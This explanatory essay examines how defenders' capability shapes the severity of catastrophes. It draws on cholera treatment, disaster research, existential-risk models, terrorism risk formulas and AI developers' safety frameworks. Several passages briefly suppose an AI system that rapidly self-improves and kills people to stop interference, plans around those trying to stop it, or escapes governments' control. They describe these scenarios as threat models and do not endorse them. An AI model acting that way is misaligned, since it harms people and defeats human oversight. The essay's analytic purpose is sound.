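# How Defender Capability Affects the Severity of AI Catastrophes

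## Hazard, severity and defender capability

The severity of a catastrophe is the expected loss if it happens. It depends on the event and on what the people facing it know, what they have built and how fast they can use it. Assessments of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) include estimates of the severity of possible future events, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack. Defences may improve or weaken before such an event, so an estimate based on today's defences may misstate how bad it would be.

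Cholera shows how much defender capability can change the severity of a hazard. The bacterium *Vibrio cholerae* causes diarrhoea so heavy that a patient can die of dehydration within hours. According to StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, more than half of cases can end in death without appropriate treatment, but fewer than one in a hundred do with prompt rehydration and antibiotics. The core of the treatment is water with sugar and salts, which researchers in Dhaka and Calcutta turned into a drinkable therapy in the late 1960s. The bacterium did not have to change for the death rate to fall, and a patient who goes untreated today still faces roughly the same risk of death as before the therapy existed.

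In 1971, cholera broke out among refugees from the Bangladesh war of independence. In one camp, the physician Dilip Mahalanabis was short of intravenous fluid and gave most patients the new oral rehydration drink. Fontaine and Newton's *A revolution in the management of diarrhoea* reports that about 3% of patients there died, compared with 20–30% in camps that used only intravenous fluids. Patients were not randomly assigned to camps, so other differences between the camps may explain part of this very large gap.

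### Terms

A hazard is the thing or event that can cause harm, described without reference to who faces it. For cholera, the hazard is the bacterium, its toxin and the way it spreads. Exposure is the people, property or systems within the hazard's reach. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms them when it occurs.

It is hard to describe a hazard without also describing the defender. The cholera entry in the hazard catalogue of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) gives a fatality rate below 1% with early and proper treatment, a figure that depends on clinics as well as on the bacterium. Vulnerability and defence overlap in a similar way. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines the term by the conditions that make people more susceptible to a hazard, and refers readers to a separate entry, "capacity", for whatever helps them cope. But a village with no rehydration salts is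 both susceptible and short of capacity, and an analyst who enters the missing salts under both headings counts them twice. It is cleaner to treat defender capability, meaning what those at risk can do to block, limit or repair the harm, as one cause of vulnerability, alongside others such as age and general health.

Likelihood is the chance that an event happens within some period, and severity is the expected loss if it does. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss over the period. Defence can reduce either. For example, clean water makes a cholera outbreak less likely, while rehydrating patients reduces deaths without much changing the chance of an outbreak.

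Risk analysts also distinguish inherent risk, the risk before they count any safeguards, from residual risk, which the United Nations defines as the risk that remains even with effective risk-reduction measures in place. Inherent risk depends heavily on the baseline, and more than one baseline can be reasonable. For the refugees of 1971, a reasonable baseline could be no care at all, with more than half of cases fatal, or the intravenous-only care of the neighbouring camps, with 20–30% fatal. When analysts estimate risk "without safeguards", they usually leave out one or two named safeguards and assume that hospitals and water pipes are still in place.

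The definition of a catastrophe can depend on defender capability. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for UNDRR, defines global catastrophic risks as events that could bring widespread disaster "beyond the collective capability" of governments and the private sector to control. Under that definition, an event could no longer count as a global catastrophic risk because governments had become more capable, even if the hazard had not changed. Yet Stauffer and colleagues observe that the academic literature on such risks looks mainly at hazards.

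### The four parts of defender capability

A defence works only if people know a specific countermeasure (such as a vaccine or a software patch), have made enough of it, have delivered it to those at risk, and can use it in time.

Defenders can know how to treat a disease and still be unable to deliver the treatment. In 1970 doctors already knew that saline dripped into a vein saves cholera patients. But the saline came in glass bottles, and flying a one-litre bottle to Africa cost many times more than the fluid inside, as Dhiman Barua, who worked on cholera at the World Health Organization (WHO), recalled in *Miracle cure for an old scourge* (2009). Powdered salts in sealed foil packets solved the weight problem, but trained staff were also scarce. Only two members of Mahalanabis's team could give intravenous fluids, so patients' relatives fetched the oral solution from drums in cups and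 mugs, against the expert advice of the day. *The History of Intravenous and Oral Rehydration and Maintenance Therapy of Cholera* lists cost, missing supplies, a lack of trained staff and government inaction as the factors that had kept life-saving care from patients in what is now Bangladesh.

Timing should be treated as a separate factor because people can receive an available treatment too late. During a cholera outbreak among Mozambican refugees in Malawi in 1990, 68 of 1,931 patients died, and 63% of the deaths occurred within a day of admission to hospital. *Epidemic cholera among refugees in Malawi, Africa* (1997) gives late arrival and inadequate early rehydration as possible reasons.

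If any one of the four is missing, the other three save nobody. The United Nations describes early-warning systems similarly. They combine knowledge of the risk, forecasting, communication and preparedness, and a failure in one component can make the whole system fail. A list of inventions is therefore a poor guide to what defenders can do. WHO's *Cholera* (2026), for example, describes the disease as easily treatable and says treatment centres should keep the death rate below 1%. Yet countries reported 7,870 cholera deaths in 2025, the most since 1999. Many patients never reach a centre, and in 2024 one death in four happened outside health facilities, according to WHO figures reported by the news site MyJoyOnline. Vaccines are also in short supply. Since October 2022 campaigns have given people a single dose, although adults need two for full protection. Demand still strains the supply,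 even though it grew from about 30 million doses in 2022 to about 80 million in 2025.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, instead divides defence into three stages: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it reaches global scale, and surviving it if it does. The four parts apply within each stage. Emergency food stocks, for example, help people survive only if someone has stored the food and can distribute it before people starve.

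### A worked example

Severity is then a function of the hazard, H, and of the defence in place at a date t, which one can write as S = S(H, D_t). An invented case puts numbers on it. An infection reaches a million people and kills 30% of those who have no protection. A drug prevents 90% of the deaths among the people it reaches. The expected number of deaths is

S = N × f × (1 − c × e)

where N is the number of people exposed, f the share who die if unprotected, c the coverage (the share of people whom the drug reaches in time) and e its effectiveness (the share of deaths it prevents among them). N is the exposure, and the rest of the formula gives the vulnerability of the average exposed person.

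| Coverage (c) | Share of deaths prevented (c × e) | Expected deaths (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 300,000 |
| 50% | 45% | 165,000 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 43,500 |

The top row applies both when nobody has discovered the drug and when the recipe is in a journal but nobody has made or shipped a dose. In either case, coverage is zero and 300,000 people die. A published recipe leaves defenders with less to do before they can lower the death toll, but it does not reduce deaths in an outbreak that starts today.

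Each percentage point of coverage saves 2,700 lives, and even full coverage leaves 30,000 dead. Defence can also change which of two hazards is more severe. Suppose a second infection kills only 5% of unprotected people, but no drug exists for it. Among a million people it kills 50,000, more than the far deadlier first infection kills at 95% coverage. Ranking the two by lethality alone would therefore give the wrong order at that coverage, although it would have been correct before the drug was in use.

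Delay lowers effective coverage, c. If 95% of people have the drug at home but only half of them take it early enough, c is 47.5% and 171,750 people die. The expected toll is also 171,750 if an analyst gives even odds to a drug programme reaching nobody or 95% of people, though the actual toll will then be either 300,000 or 43,500. A single severity figure can therefore completely hide different assumptions about defence.

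The formula is crude in some important ways. It assumes that people the drug doesn't reach are no more likely to die than everyone else, but they may well be the poorest and live farthest from a clinic. It treats N as fixed, although a vaccine that slowed the infection's spread would reduce N too.

The value of e does not depend on the drug alone. Before antibiotics, bloodstream infection with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* killed 82% of patients. *Staphylococcus aureus Bacteremia, Australia* (Collignon, Nimmo and colleagues, 2005) gives a median death rate across studies, with antibiotics, of 25% for strains that the drug methicillin can kill and 34.2% for strains that resist it. If taken at face value, the fall from 82% to 25% implies an e of about 0.7. The true value is probably higher, because most patients before antibiotics were young and had no underlying disease, so they presumably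 had a better chance of surviving to begin with. Whatever the true value, drug resistance, a feature of the hazard, goes along with a smaller benefit from treatment.

### Three versions of the thesis

The claim that severity depends on the defender can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

- The strong version: the defender sets the severity, and the hazard hardly matters.
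- The moderate version: hazard and defence set the severity jointly.
- The procedural version: every estimate of severity should carry a date and a stated assumption about defence.

The strong version holds that differences in c × e between places or decades matter far more than differences in N × f between hazards. Cholera fits this well, because its death rate can fall more than fiftyfold while the bacterium stays the same. PreventionWeb's general introduction, *Understanding disaster risk*, comes close to this view with the line "Hazards do not have to turn into disasters." But cholera is a favourable example, because its treatment is cheap and works extremely well. A hazard with e close to zero would count heavily against the strong version, since coverage then makes no difference and N × f decides the outcome. Such hazards may not be rare among the worst ones. Stauffer and colleagues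 list the ability to bypass established response and recovery capacity as a trait shared by hazards with global escalation potential.

The moderate version is already close to official doctrine. The United Nations defines disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies a related scheme to AI, multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, though it calls this a heuristic and not a literal equation. Its example is polio, where vaccination campaigns sharply reduced the risk without eliminating the virus. Hardly anyone would deny that hazard and defence both matter, so the moderate version adds little until someone shows how much each contributes to a particular danger. An assessor could safely leave out better defence if it would change the toll of an AI-assisted attack by 5%, but the estimate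 would be badly wrong if it would change the toll by a factor of seven, as in the invented example.

The procedural version does not depend on the size of the effect. It requires an analyst to write "43,500 deaths, with this year's drug stocks and 95% coverage" instead of the number alone. This is already normal practice on paper for disasters, since the United Nations includes judging the effectiveness of coping capacities in its definition of risk assessment. The Federation of American Scientists urges policymakers to make their assumptions about AI explicit enough to test and update. An undated estimate can be too high or too low. Defences can decay, and an assessor who reused the cholera death toll from a better year would have been too optimistic about 2025. Writing an assumption down lets other people see where a severity figure came from and recalculate it when circumstances change.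 It does not make the assumption correct, and analysts may be no better at predicting coverage than at predicting the hazard.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has already prompted a dispute over defender capability. It follows a leading AI system as it gains overwhelming economic and destructive power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario implicitly holds everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities roughly constant. He called this incompatible with the scenario's own prediction that cures for cancer and even ageing would exist by 2029. Even if Buterin is wrong about how much stronger defenders would be by then, it is fair to ask what the scenario assumes about their capabilities, and for which year.

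## Arguments that severity depends on the defender

On 1 November 1755 an earthquake, a tsunami and fires destroyed much of Lisbon. Voltaire responded with a poem attacking Alexander Pope's and Gottfried Leibniz's view that God made the best possible world. Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected in a letter of August 1756 (*Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*). He wrote that people, rather than nature, had put twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys in one place. He argued that if people had lived farther apart, the losses would have been fewer "or perhaps none at all", because everyone would have fled at the first shock. Instead, he wrote, many stayed with their property or died trying to fetch clothes, papers or money.

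Rousseau argued that spreading people out would have reduced their exposure, that lower buildings would have made them less vulnerable, and that residents could have left at once with the means they already had. He gave no evidence that a scattered population would have escaped almost unharmed. He was partly making a theological point, that Voltaire could not blame God for the loss if people had caused most of it themselves.

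### Disaster research

Two centuries later, disaster researchers used similar reasoning to hold societies responsible. In 1976 Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters" in *Nature*. They argued that disasters had become more frequent over the preceding decades without any matching change in geology or climate, so the population's growing vulnerability had to explain the rise. Many academics and development workers were unenthusiastic at first because they thought of disasters as inevitable, or as acts of God.

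The idea that vulnerability helps explain disasters is now standard in disaster research. Kelman and Golding give the usual argument in *Unnatural hazards*. A hazard only sometimes leads to disaster, so vulnerability must account for the difference. Others go further. The journal article *Disaster vulnerability by demographics?* calls vulnerabilities "the fundamental cause of disasters", and Sapiens' *Natural Disasters Are Less Natural Than You Think* says that social conditions influence a disaster's severity far more than the hazard's force does.

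Kelman and Golding's argument is sound, but it shows only that vulnerability matters, not that the hazard matters less. Suppose a moderate earthquake kills 1 in 1,000 people in a well-built town and 10 in 1,000 in a badly built one, while a very strong earthquake kills 20 and 200 in 1,000. Poor construction multiplies the deaths by ten, and the stronger earthquake multiplies them by twenty. A researcher who compared only moderate earthquakes would attribute all the difference in death rates to construction, while one who compared only well-built towns would attribute it all to the strength of the earthquake. How much each factor matters depends on the range of cases. Seismologists can estimate that range from a long record of earthquakes, but there is no such record for advanced AI.

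"Fundamental cause" makes more sense as a claim about responsibility. People can change building codes but not geological faults, so it is reasonable to concentrate on the codes. But people build AI systems, so they can change the hazard as well as the defence. This removes one of the main reasons for treating vulnerability as more fundamental than the hazard.

### Deutsch on knowledge and forecasts of doom

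The physicist David Deutsch makes a much more general claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that insufficient knowledge causes all evils. He calls this the principle of optimism. In the central passage, reproduced in Mochi's flashcard deck *9 — Optimism*, he argues that if the laws of physics permit something, only a lack of know-how can make it technologically impossible. He reasons that a sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics rules out turning that object into the same person in good health, so a cure exists for every disease, whether or not anyone has found it. He makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge making up the patient's personality.

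In terms of the drug example in the previous section, Deutsch is arguing that treatment could one day be nearly 100% effective against almost any infection. He makes no claim about today's drugs or how many people will get them.

His principle depends on how broadly one understands "knowledge". When the journalist John Horgan asked about world peace in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch answered that war is an evil and therefore also comes from a lack of knowledge. In a 2015 debate with Deutsch, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, the astronomer Martin Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. On that view, people could know exactly how to prevent a catastrophe and still fail to do it, as they do with cholera deaths. If Deutsch replied that getting people to act is also a matter of knowing how, then any failure would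 count as a lack of knowledge, and the principle would be of little help in estimating a death toll.

Knowledge also helps attackers. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a mostly admiring essay, raises the case of the terrorist group ISIS learning to build nuclear weapons. Deutsch can consistently say that the victims would have lacked the knowledge to stop an attack. But the world could still become more dangerous as total knowledge grows, if people learn how to attack before they learn how to defend.

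Deutsch's second argument concerns forecasts. He distinguishes prediction from prophecy. Prediction follows from present knowledge, while prophecy, according to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, rests on an inability to imagine future knowledge. According to noah's notes, a personal website, he also argues that if new knowledge will significantly affect how something turns out, no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome. The site gives the example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who thought in 1894 that all the important fundamental laws had been discovered. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within years. A forecast of doom can make the same mistake if it weighs future dangers against present remedies. Buterin's criticism of *AI 2027* is similar.

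Deutsch accepts that humanity could end. In a 2023 interview, Naval's *David Deutsch*, he says that a planet from another galaxy could hit the Earth at half the speed of light, and that no known theory rules it out. But he objects to using such a possibility as an argument about what to do unless someone can explain why it should happen rather than one of infinitely many others. He puts an "AGI apocalypse" (AGI is AI with general abilities like a person's) in the same class.

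This argument is weaker against AI risk than it first looks. If the growth of knowledge makes the future unpredictable, nobody can forecast that a remedy will arrive in time or that no one will invent a worse weapon. A forecaster can also give some weight to a future remedy without knowing what it will be, and anyone who thinks their own estimates are too gloomy can lower them. Deutsch's complaint about unexplained doom doesn't apply to a warning that describes, step by step, how an AI system could help someone make a pathogen. Such a warning may be wrong, but it isn't arbitrary in the way the runaway planet is.

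The most important reply is that a soluble problem may not be solved soon enough. Deutsch allows for this when he attributes failure to not knowing enough "in time" and accepts that the laws of physics may forbid eliminating an evil in a given time with the available resources. Fallible Pieces also stresses that problems are soluble in principle, but that there is no guarantee anyone will solve them. If a drug takes ten years to discover and an infection takes one year to spread, the drug saves nobody in that outbreak. So Deutsch gives a good reason not to assume that defences will stay as they are, but his argument doesn't imply that they will be adequate on a particular date.

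### Vulnerability to existential hazards

Ignorance is only one of the reasons why a society may lack a defence. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, try to classify the others. They write about existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its potential, and they think that research on the subject has concentrated too much on hazards. From disaster research they take the formula

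Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" defines a hazard as the outside danger that kills people, and a vulnerability as the weakness in human systems that lets it do so. It defines exposure as the point where the two meet, which is somewhat looser than defining it as the people, property and systems within a hazard's reach. "Boring apocalypses" are slow collapses in which an already fragile society succumbs to an ordinary shock. The paper sorts vulnerabilities by how they arise and gives legal parallels for all but the first type.

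| Type | Legal parallel | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | None | Humans need a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | Omission | No warning system for supervolcanoes; no asteroid defence |
| Active | Negligence | Centralised power grids that a solar flare could disable |
| Intentional | Intention | Nuclear missiles that governments keep ready to launch on warning |

The two passive examples differ in whether the necessary technology had been invented, which matters for severity. Liu and colleagues list the technology for a supervolcano warning system as not yet invented, whereas asteroid defence technology existed but nobody had deployed it. An assessor might expect the gap in asteroid defence to close much faster if both were funded.

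Active and intentional vulnerabilities are more of a problem for the idea that defence improves as societies advance. Global farming feeds more people by relying on a few staple crops, which makes an engineered crop disease more dangerous. Governments also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. Liu and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. A defence against one hazard can also make another worse. AI-assisted surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or undermine nuclear deterrence by revealing where a country hides its weapons. Defender capability, the D in S(H, D_t), therefore has to be defined for a particular hazard rather than treated as a single quantity that rises with technology.

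Liu and colleagues concede that for a small set of extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, and people can only deal with the hazard itself. For other hazards, they don't estimate how much any factor contributes. They also describe AI as a technology that can pose existential hazards, but their table lists misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) as an intentional vulnerability. If the same thing can count as either a hazard or a vulnerability, the share of a risk that comes from vulnerability depends partly on the choice of category.

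### Three layers and a product

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by dividing the path to extinction into stages instead of causes. They assign a probability to each of their three layers of defence. Let c be the probability that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then gets past the response and becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe then overcomes humanity's remaining ability to survive. (The letters are theirs, and have nothing to do with the coverage and effectiveness of the drug.) The probability of extinction is

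p = c × g × e

Because p is the product of c, g and e, halving any one of them halves p. If, for illustration, they were 20%, 10% and 5%, p would be 0.1%, and halving any of the three would bring it to 0.05%. Taking four percentage points off c, however, would lower p only to 0.08%, while taking four points off e would lower it to 0.02%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor can be halved the most times with a given amount of money. They add that a probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global whatever anyone does, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and on securing food for afterwards.

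The result holds for the probability of extinction but not for the number of deaths. Suppose a contained catastrophe kills 10 million people, a global one kills 1 billion, and extinction kills 8 billion.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Severity: expected deaths if a catastrophe happens | Expected deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 144 million | 28.8 million |
| Halve c (prevention) | 0.05% | 144 million | 14.4 million |
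| Halve g (response) | 0.05% | 77 million | 15.4 million |
| Halve e (survival) | 0.05% | 126.5 million | 25.3 million |

Better prevention doesn't change severity, a better response nearly halves it, and better odds of surviving a global catastrophe reduce it by only about 12%. Someone who cares most about extinction, because it would also end all future generations, will value the three improvements equally, but someone who counts deaths will not.

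The formula for p is always correct, because g and e are conditional probabilities. The claim that halving one factor halves p also assumes that the other two factors stay the same. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such interactions, and mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. The assumption can also fail because of selection. If better policing halves c by stopping the least competent terrorists, the attacks that still get through come from more competent groups, so g might rise from 10% to 15%, and p would fall by a quarter instead of a half.

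How much a response can achieve also depends on how a catastrophe grows. An epidemic grows through many small steps, which gives people many chances to slow it. Other catastrophes grow in one or two large steps, such as a nuclear war that a few people can start. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include in this second group a scenario in which an AI system unexpectedly improves itself very quickly and then kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. They also note that an adversary trying to leave no survivors can anticipate survival plans and act against them. A food store that would protect people after an asteroid impact might be much less useful against such an adversary.

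### From the use of AI to its impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024; last revised January 2025) applies a similar chain to AI in general. Developers create an AI capability, and it becomes available to users. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. That use leads to an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact, such as lost lives or economic damage. Bernardi and colleagues hold the first two steps fixed and ask what society can change about the rest. They call such changes adaptation.

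One of their examples is a criminal who uses an AI model to write phishing emails, which trick employees into giving away access to a company's files. Society can intervene in three places:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- Defence reduces the initial harm once the use has happened. The company can train staff to recognise phishing, and limit access to sensitive files to a few people.
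- Remedy reduces the impact once the criminal has the files. If the company makes weapons, it can keep some false documents on its servers to mislead a foreign government that buys the stolen ones.

The expected damage differs between these cases even though the AI model is equally capable in all of them. They clearly illustrate the claim that severity depends on the defender, but they aren't evidence of how large the effect is. Bernardi and colleagues say they are not assessing the merits of the measures they list.

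They concentrate on society because controlling AI systems themselves becomes harder as costs fall. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a given system, rules for developers have to cover more of them.

Holding AI capability and its spread fixed is useful for analysis, but in practice both may change. Bernardi and colleagues hope that better adaptation will make it safer to release models openly. If developers respond to better defences by releasing more powerful models more widely, some of the safety gain will disappear. Bernardi and colleagues warn that adaptation should not give developers free rein to make risky decisions.

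The scheme works least well for loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could disempower harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities break up or block corporate arrangements that hurt consumers. But a government can do this only if it still has power over the AI systems. Their "defence" also includes work to make AI systems act as people wish, which changes those systems and so fits poorly with the decision to hold them fixed. Hazard and defender are easy to tell apart when a phishing campaign targets a company's staff, but they overlap when AI systems already make many of a society's decisions.

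### Where the event begins

Bernardi and colleagues say in a footnote that there are "various equally valid ways" to map the many causal steps in a real case onto their chain. So whether a defence makes an event less likely or less severe depends on which step counts as the event.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. In a hypothetical case, there is a 5% chance each year that some group tries to make and release a pathogen. Screening reduces the share of attempts that lead to a release from 10% to 2%. A release kills 100,000 people.

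| What counts as the event | Yearly likelihood, without and with screening | Severity, without and with screening | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt | 5% and 5% | 10,000 and 2,000 | 500 and 100 |
| A release | 0.5% and 0.1% | 100,000 and 100,000 | 500 and 100 |

Screening lowers the severity of an attempt by four-fifths, but it lowers the likelihood of a release rather than its severity. The expected number of deaths is the same whether the assessor defines the event as an attempt or a release. A vaccine that halved the deaths after a release would lower the severity of both. But if the assessor had defined the event as "an outbreak that kills more than 75,000 people", the vaccine would also make that event less likely.

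So part of the disagreement over whether defence affects severity may be about definitions. It still matters in practice to anyone who ranks dangers by severity before considering likelihood, as an AI developer's safety framework might. In such a ranking, screening counts as reducing severity only if the assessor starts from attempts rather than releases.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Security analysts often split the chain into the three factors that the Federation of American Scientists borrows for AI:

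Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) defines threat as the probability of an attack, vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence as the loss from a successful attack. This meaning of vulnerability is narrower than the one used in disaster research. If an attempted attack counts as the event, threat is its likelihood, and its severity is vulnerability multiplied by consequence.

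Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula because US agencies were using methods based on it to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. He argued that, among other faults, it ignores correlations between the factors and treats the actions of intelligent opponents as fixed probabilities, when such opponents adapt to what they learn. He proposed working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the defender best off after that response.

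A simple case shows how much a correlation can matter. Suppose a power station's defences are down half the time. An attacker who can see this always attacks when they are down and never when they are up. Threat and vulnerability are then both 1 in half of cases and both 0 in the rest. The average of their product is 0.5, since half of all cases end in a successful attack. But an analyst who first averages each factor gets 0.5 for threat and 0.5 for vulnerability, and multiplying them gives 0.25. That is half the true figure. In general,

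average of (T × V) = average of T × average of V + covariance of T and V

and the covariance here is 0.25. It can also be negative. If the attacker had bad information and always struck when the defences were up, no attack would succeed, and the analyst's 0.25 would be far too high.

Fortifying one port may divert terrorists to another, whereas building lower houses in Lisbon does not make an earthquake in Porto more likely. Brown and Cox give an example in which the analysis itself changes the risk. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of the ranking. The top two then have no chance of happening, because he avoids them in case the defender has prepared for them. He also avoids the bottom two, which may be too hard, and chooses the middle one.

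Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so a conventional analysis recommends defending only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance he learns that it won't and switches to A. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The conventional analysis has the right odds and death tolls for both attacks but leaves out what the attacker could learn later.

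Barry Ezell, who supports the formula, objected that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work for real terrorism analysis. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but the counterexamples show only that multiplying averages can mislead, even badly, and not how often it does. An analyst who knows that the factors are roughly independent can still use the formula, and the factors remain a reasonable list of things to ask about.

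Attackers' responses can also favour the defender. Brown and Cox note that a defender may discourage attacks by credibly revealing some of its research and countermeasures. In their example, an attacker who can investigate both A and B will sometimes learn that neither would work and give up, so the chance of any attack falls to 72%. Counting only the lives saved during an attack would then understate the defence's value.

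### Which version survives

The strong version of the thesis, that the hazard hardly matters, is false as a general claim. Liu and colleagues' extreme cases refute it, and the argument from disasters that differ in severity despite having the same hazard does not support it. The strong version may still be roughly true of a particular hazard, such as cholera, but only evidence about that hazard can show this.

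The moderate version is right that hazard (H) and defence (D_t) jointly determine severity, but they are not always separate inputs. For an accident or a natural outbreak, S(H, D_t) is a fair approximation. But for a terrorist, or an AI system that plans around the people trying to stop it, H itself depends on D_t, and a countermeasure that works well today may work less well once the adversary has learned about it.

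The procedural version is the strongest because it does not depend on hazard and defence being independent or on defences improving. However, as well as a date and a level of defence, an assessor should state where the event begins and how adversaries are likely to respond. In the screening example, the assessor would write "2,000 expected deaths per attempt, with current screening, if attackers do not change suppliers". If half of the attackers found a supplier that does not screen, 6% of attempts would lead to a release and expected deaths per attempt would be 6,000.

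## What AI risk assessments assume about defence

Buterin objected to a scenario, *AI 2027*, but the documents that developers and governments use to decide whether a model is safe enough to build or release are a better test of whether assessors hold defence fixed. The most important are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will require. An assessor following the procedural version of the thesis would give a date, a level of defence, a starting event and an assumption about how attackers respond. Most of these documents give a date, but they are much vaguer about the level of defence.

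### How the documents define severity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

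OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document the company has for legal purposes, sets a far lower threshold. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Neither document's threshold explicitly includes defence, but whether an attack reaches either one depends partly on how many victims hospitals can save.

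Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes catastrophic risks as those of the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, but gives no general death toll. It is more specific about novel chemical and biological weapons, by which it means weapons whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The toll of COVID-19 depended on lockdowns, hospitals and vaccines as well as on the virus. An equally dangerous pathogen might do much less damage if a vaccine were ready within three months, or more if people refused to take it. Anthropic doesn't say which response the comparison assumes.

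The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines several of its "critical capability levels" by whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to an estimate of harm than OpenAI's thresholds are, because estimating expected harm requires assumptions about the victims' defences. The framework does not quantify "severe".

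The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to estimate the probability and severity of harm from four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also set risk tiers based on model capabilities, and may add estimates of risk to these tiers.

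The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence and sets no thresholds. It discusses resilience directly, including stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. It also says it is uncertain whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more.

| Document | Severity | Basis of thresholds | Outside defences | What prompts a revision |
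|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Capability | Affect which harms it tracks, and the cyber thresholds | Periodic review or significant new information |
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | Existential threats or global destabilisation; COVID-19 as a yardstick for novel weapons | Capability or usage | No separate entry, but room for "additional relevant factors" | No fixed trigger; new risk reports every 3–6 months |
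| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | "Severe" harm, without a figure | Capability, partly defined by added expected harm | Implicit in expected harm | Review at least once a year |
| EU code, 2025 | Significant impact in the EU, without a death toll | Capability, with optional risk estimates | Can enter through estimates of severity | Weaker grounds for accepting a risk; yearly review of each developer's framework |
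| International AI Safety Report 2026 | How bad a harm would be, separate from its probability | None | Discussed in words | New editions |

### What capability thresholds leave out

Developers have a practical reason to base thresholds on capability. They can test before release whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, but they can't test how many people would die. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can find or build tests whose results correspond closely to the potential for harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) goes further and treats the capability itself as the hazard. In its account of a biological attack, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Hospitals and vaccines can affect the consequence, but not the hazard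 that developers measure.

Some thresholds specify the year of the tools that attackers start with. OpenAI compares what novices can do with a model to what they could do with the tools of 2021. Anthropic compares a team using a new model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. Neither specifies a year for defenders' capabilities. If countries built enough vaccine capacity after 2021 to halve the deaths from a known pathogen, a model would still give novices the same help relative to 2021 and cross the same threshold. This is fine if the threshold describes what the model can do, but crossing it would not mean that the expected death toll was unchanged.

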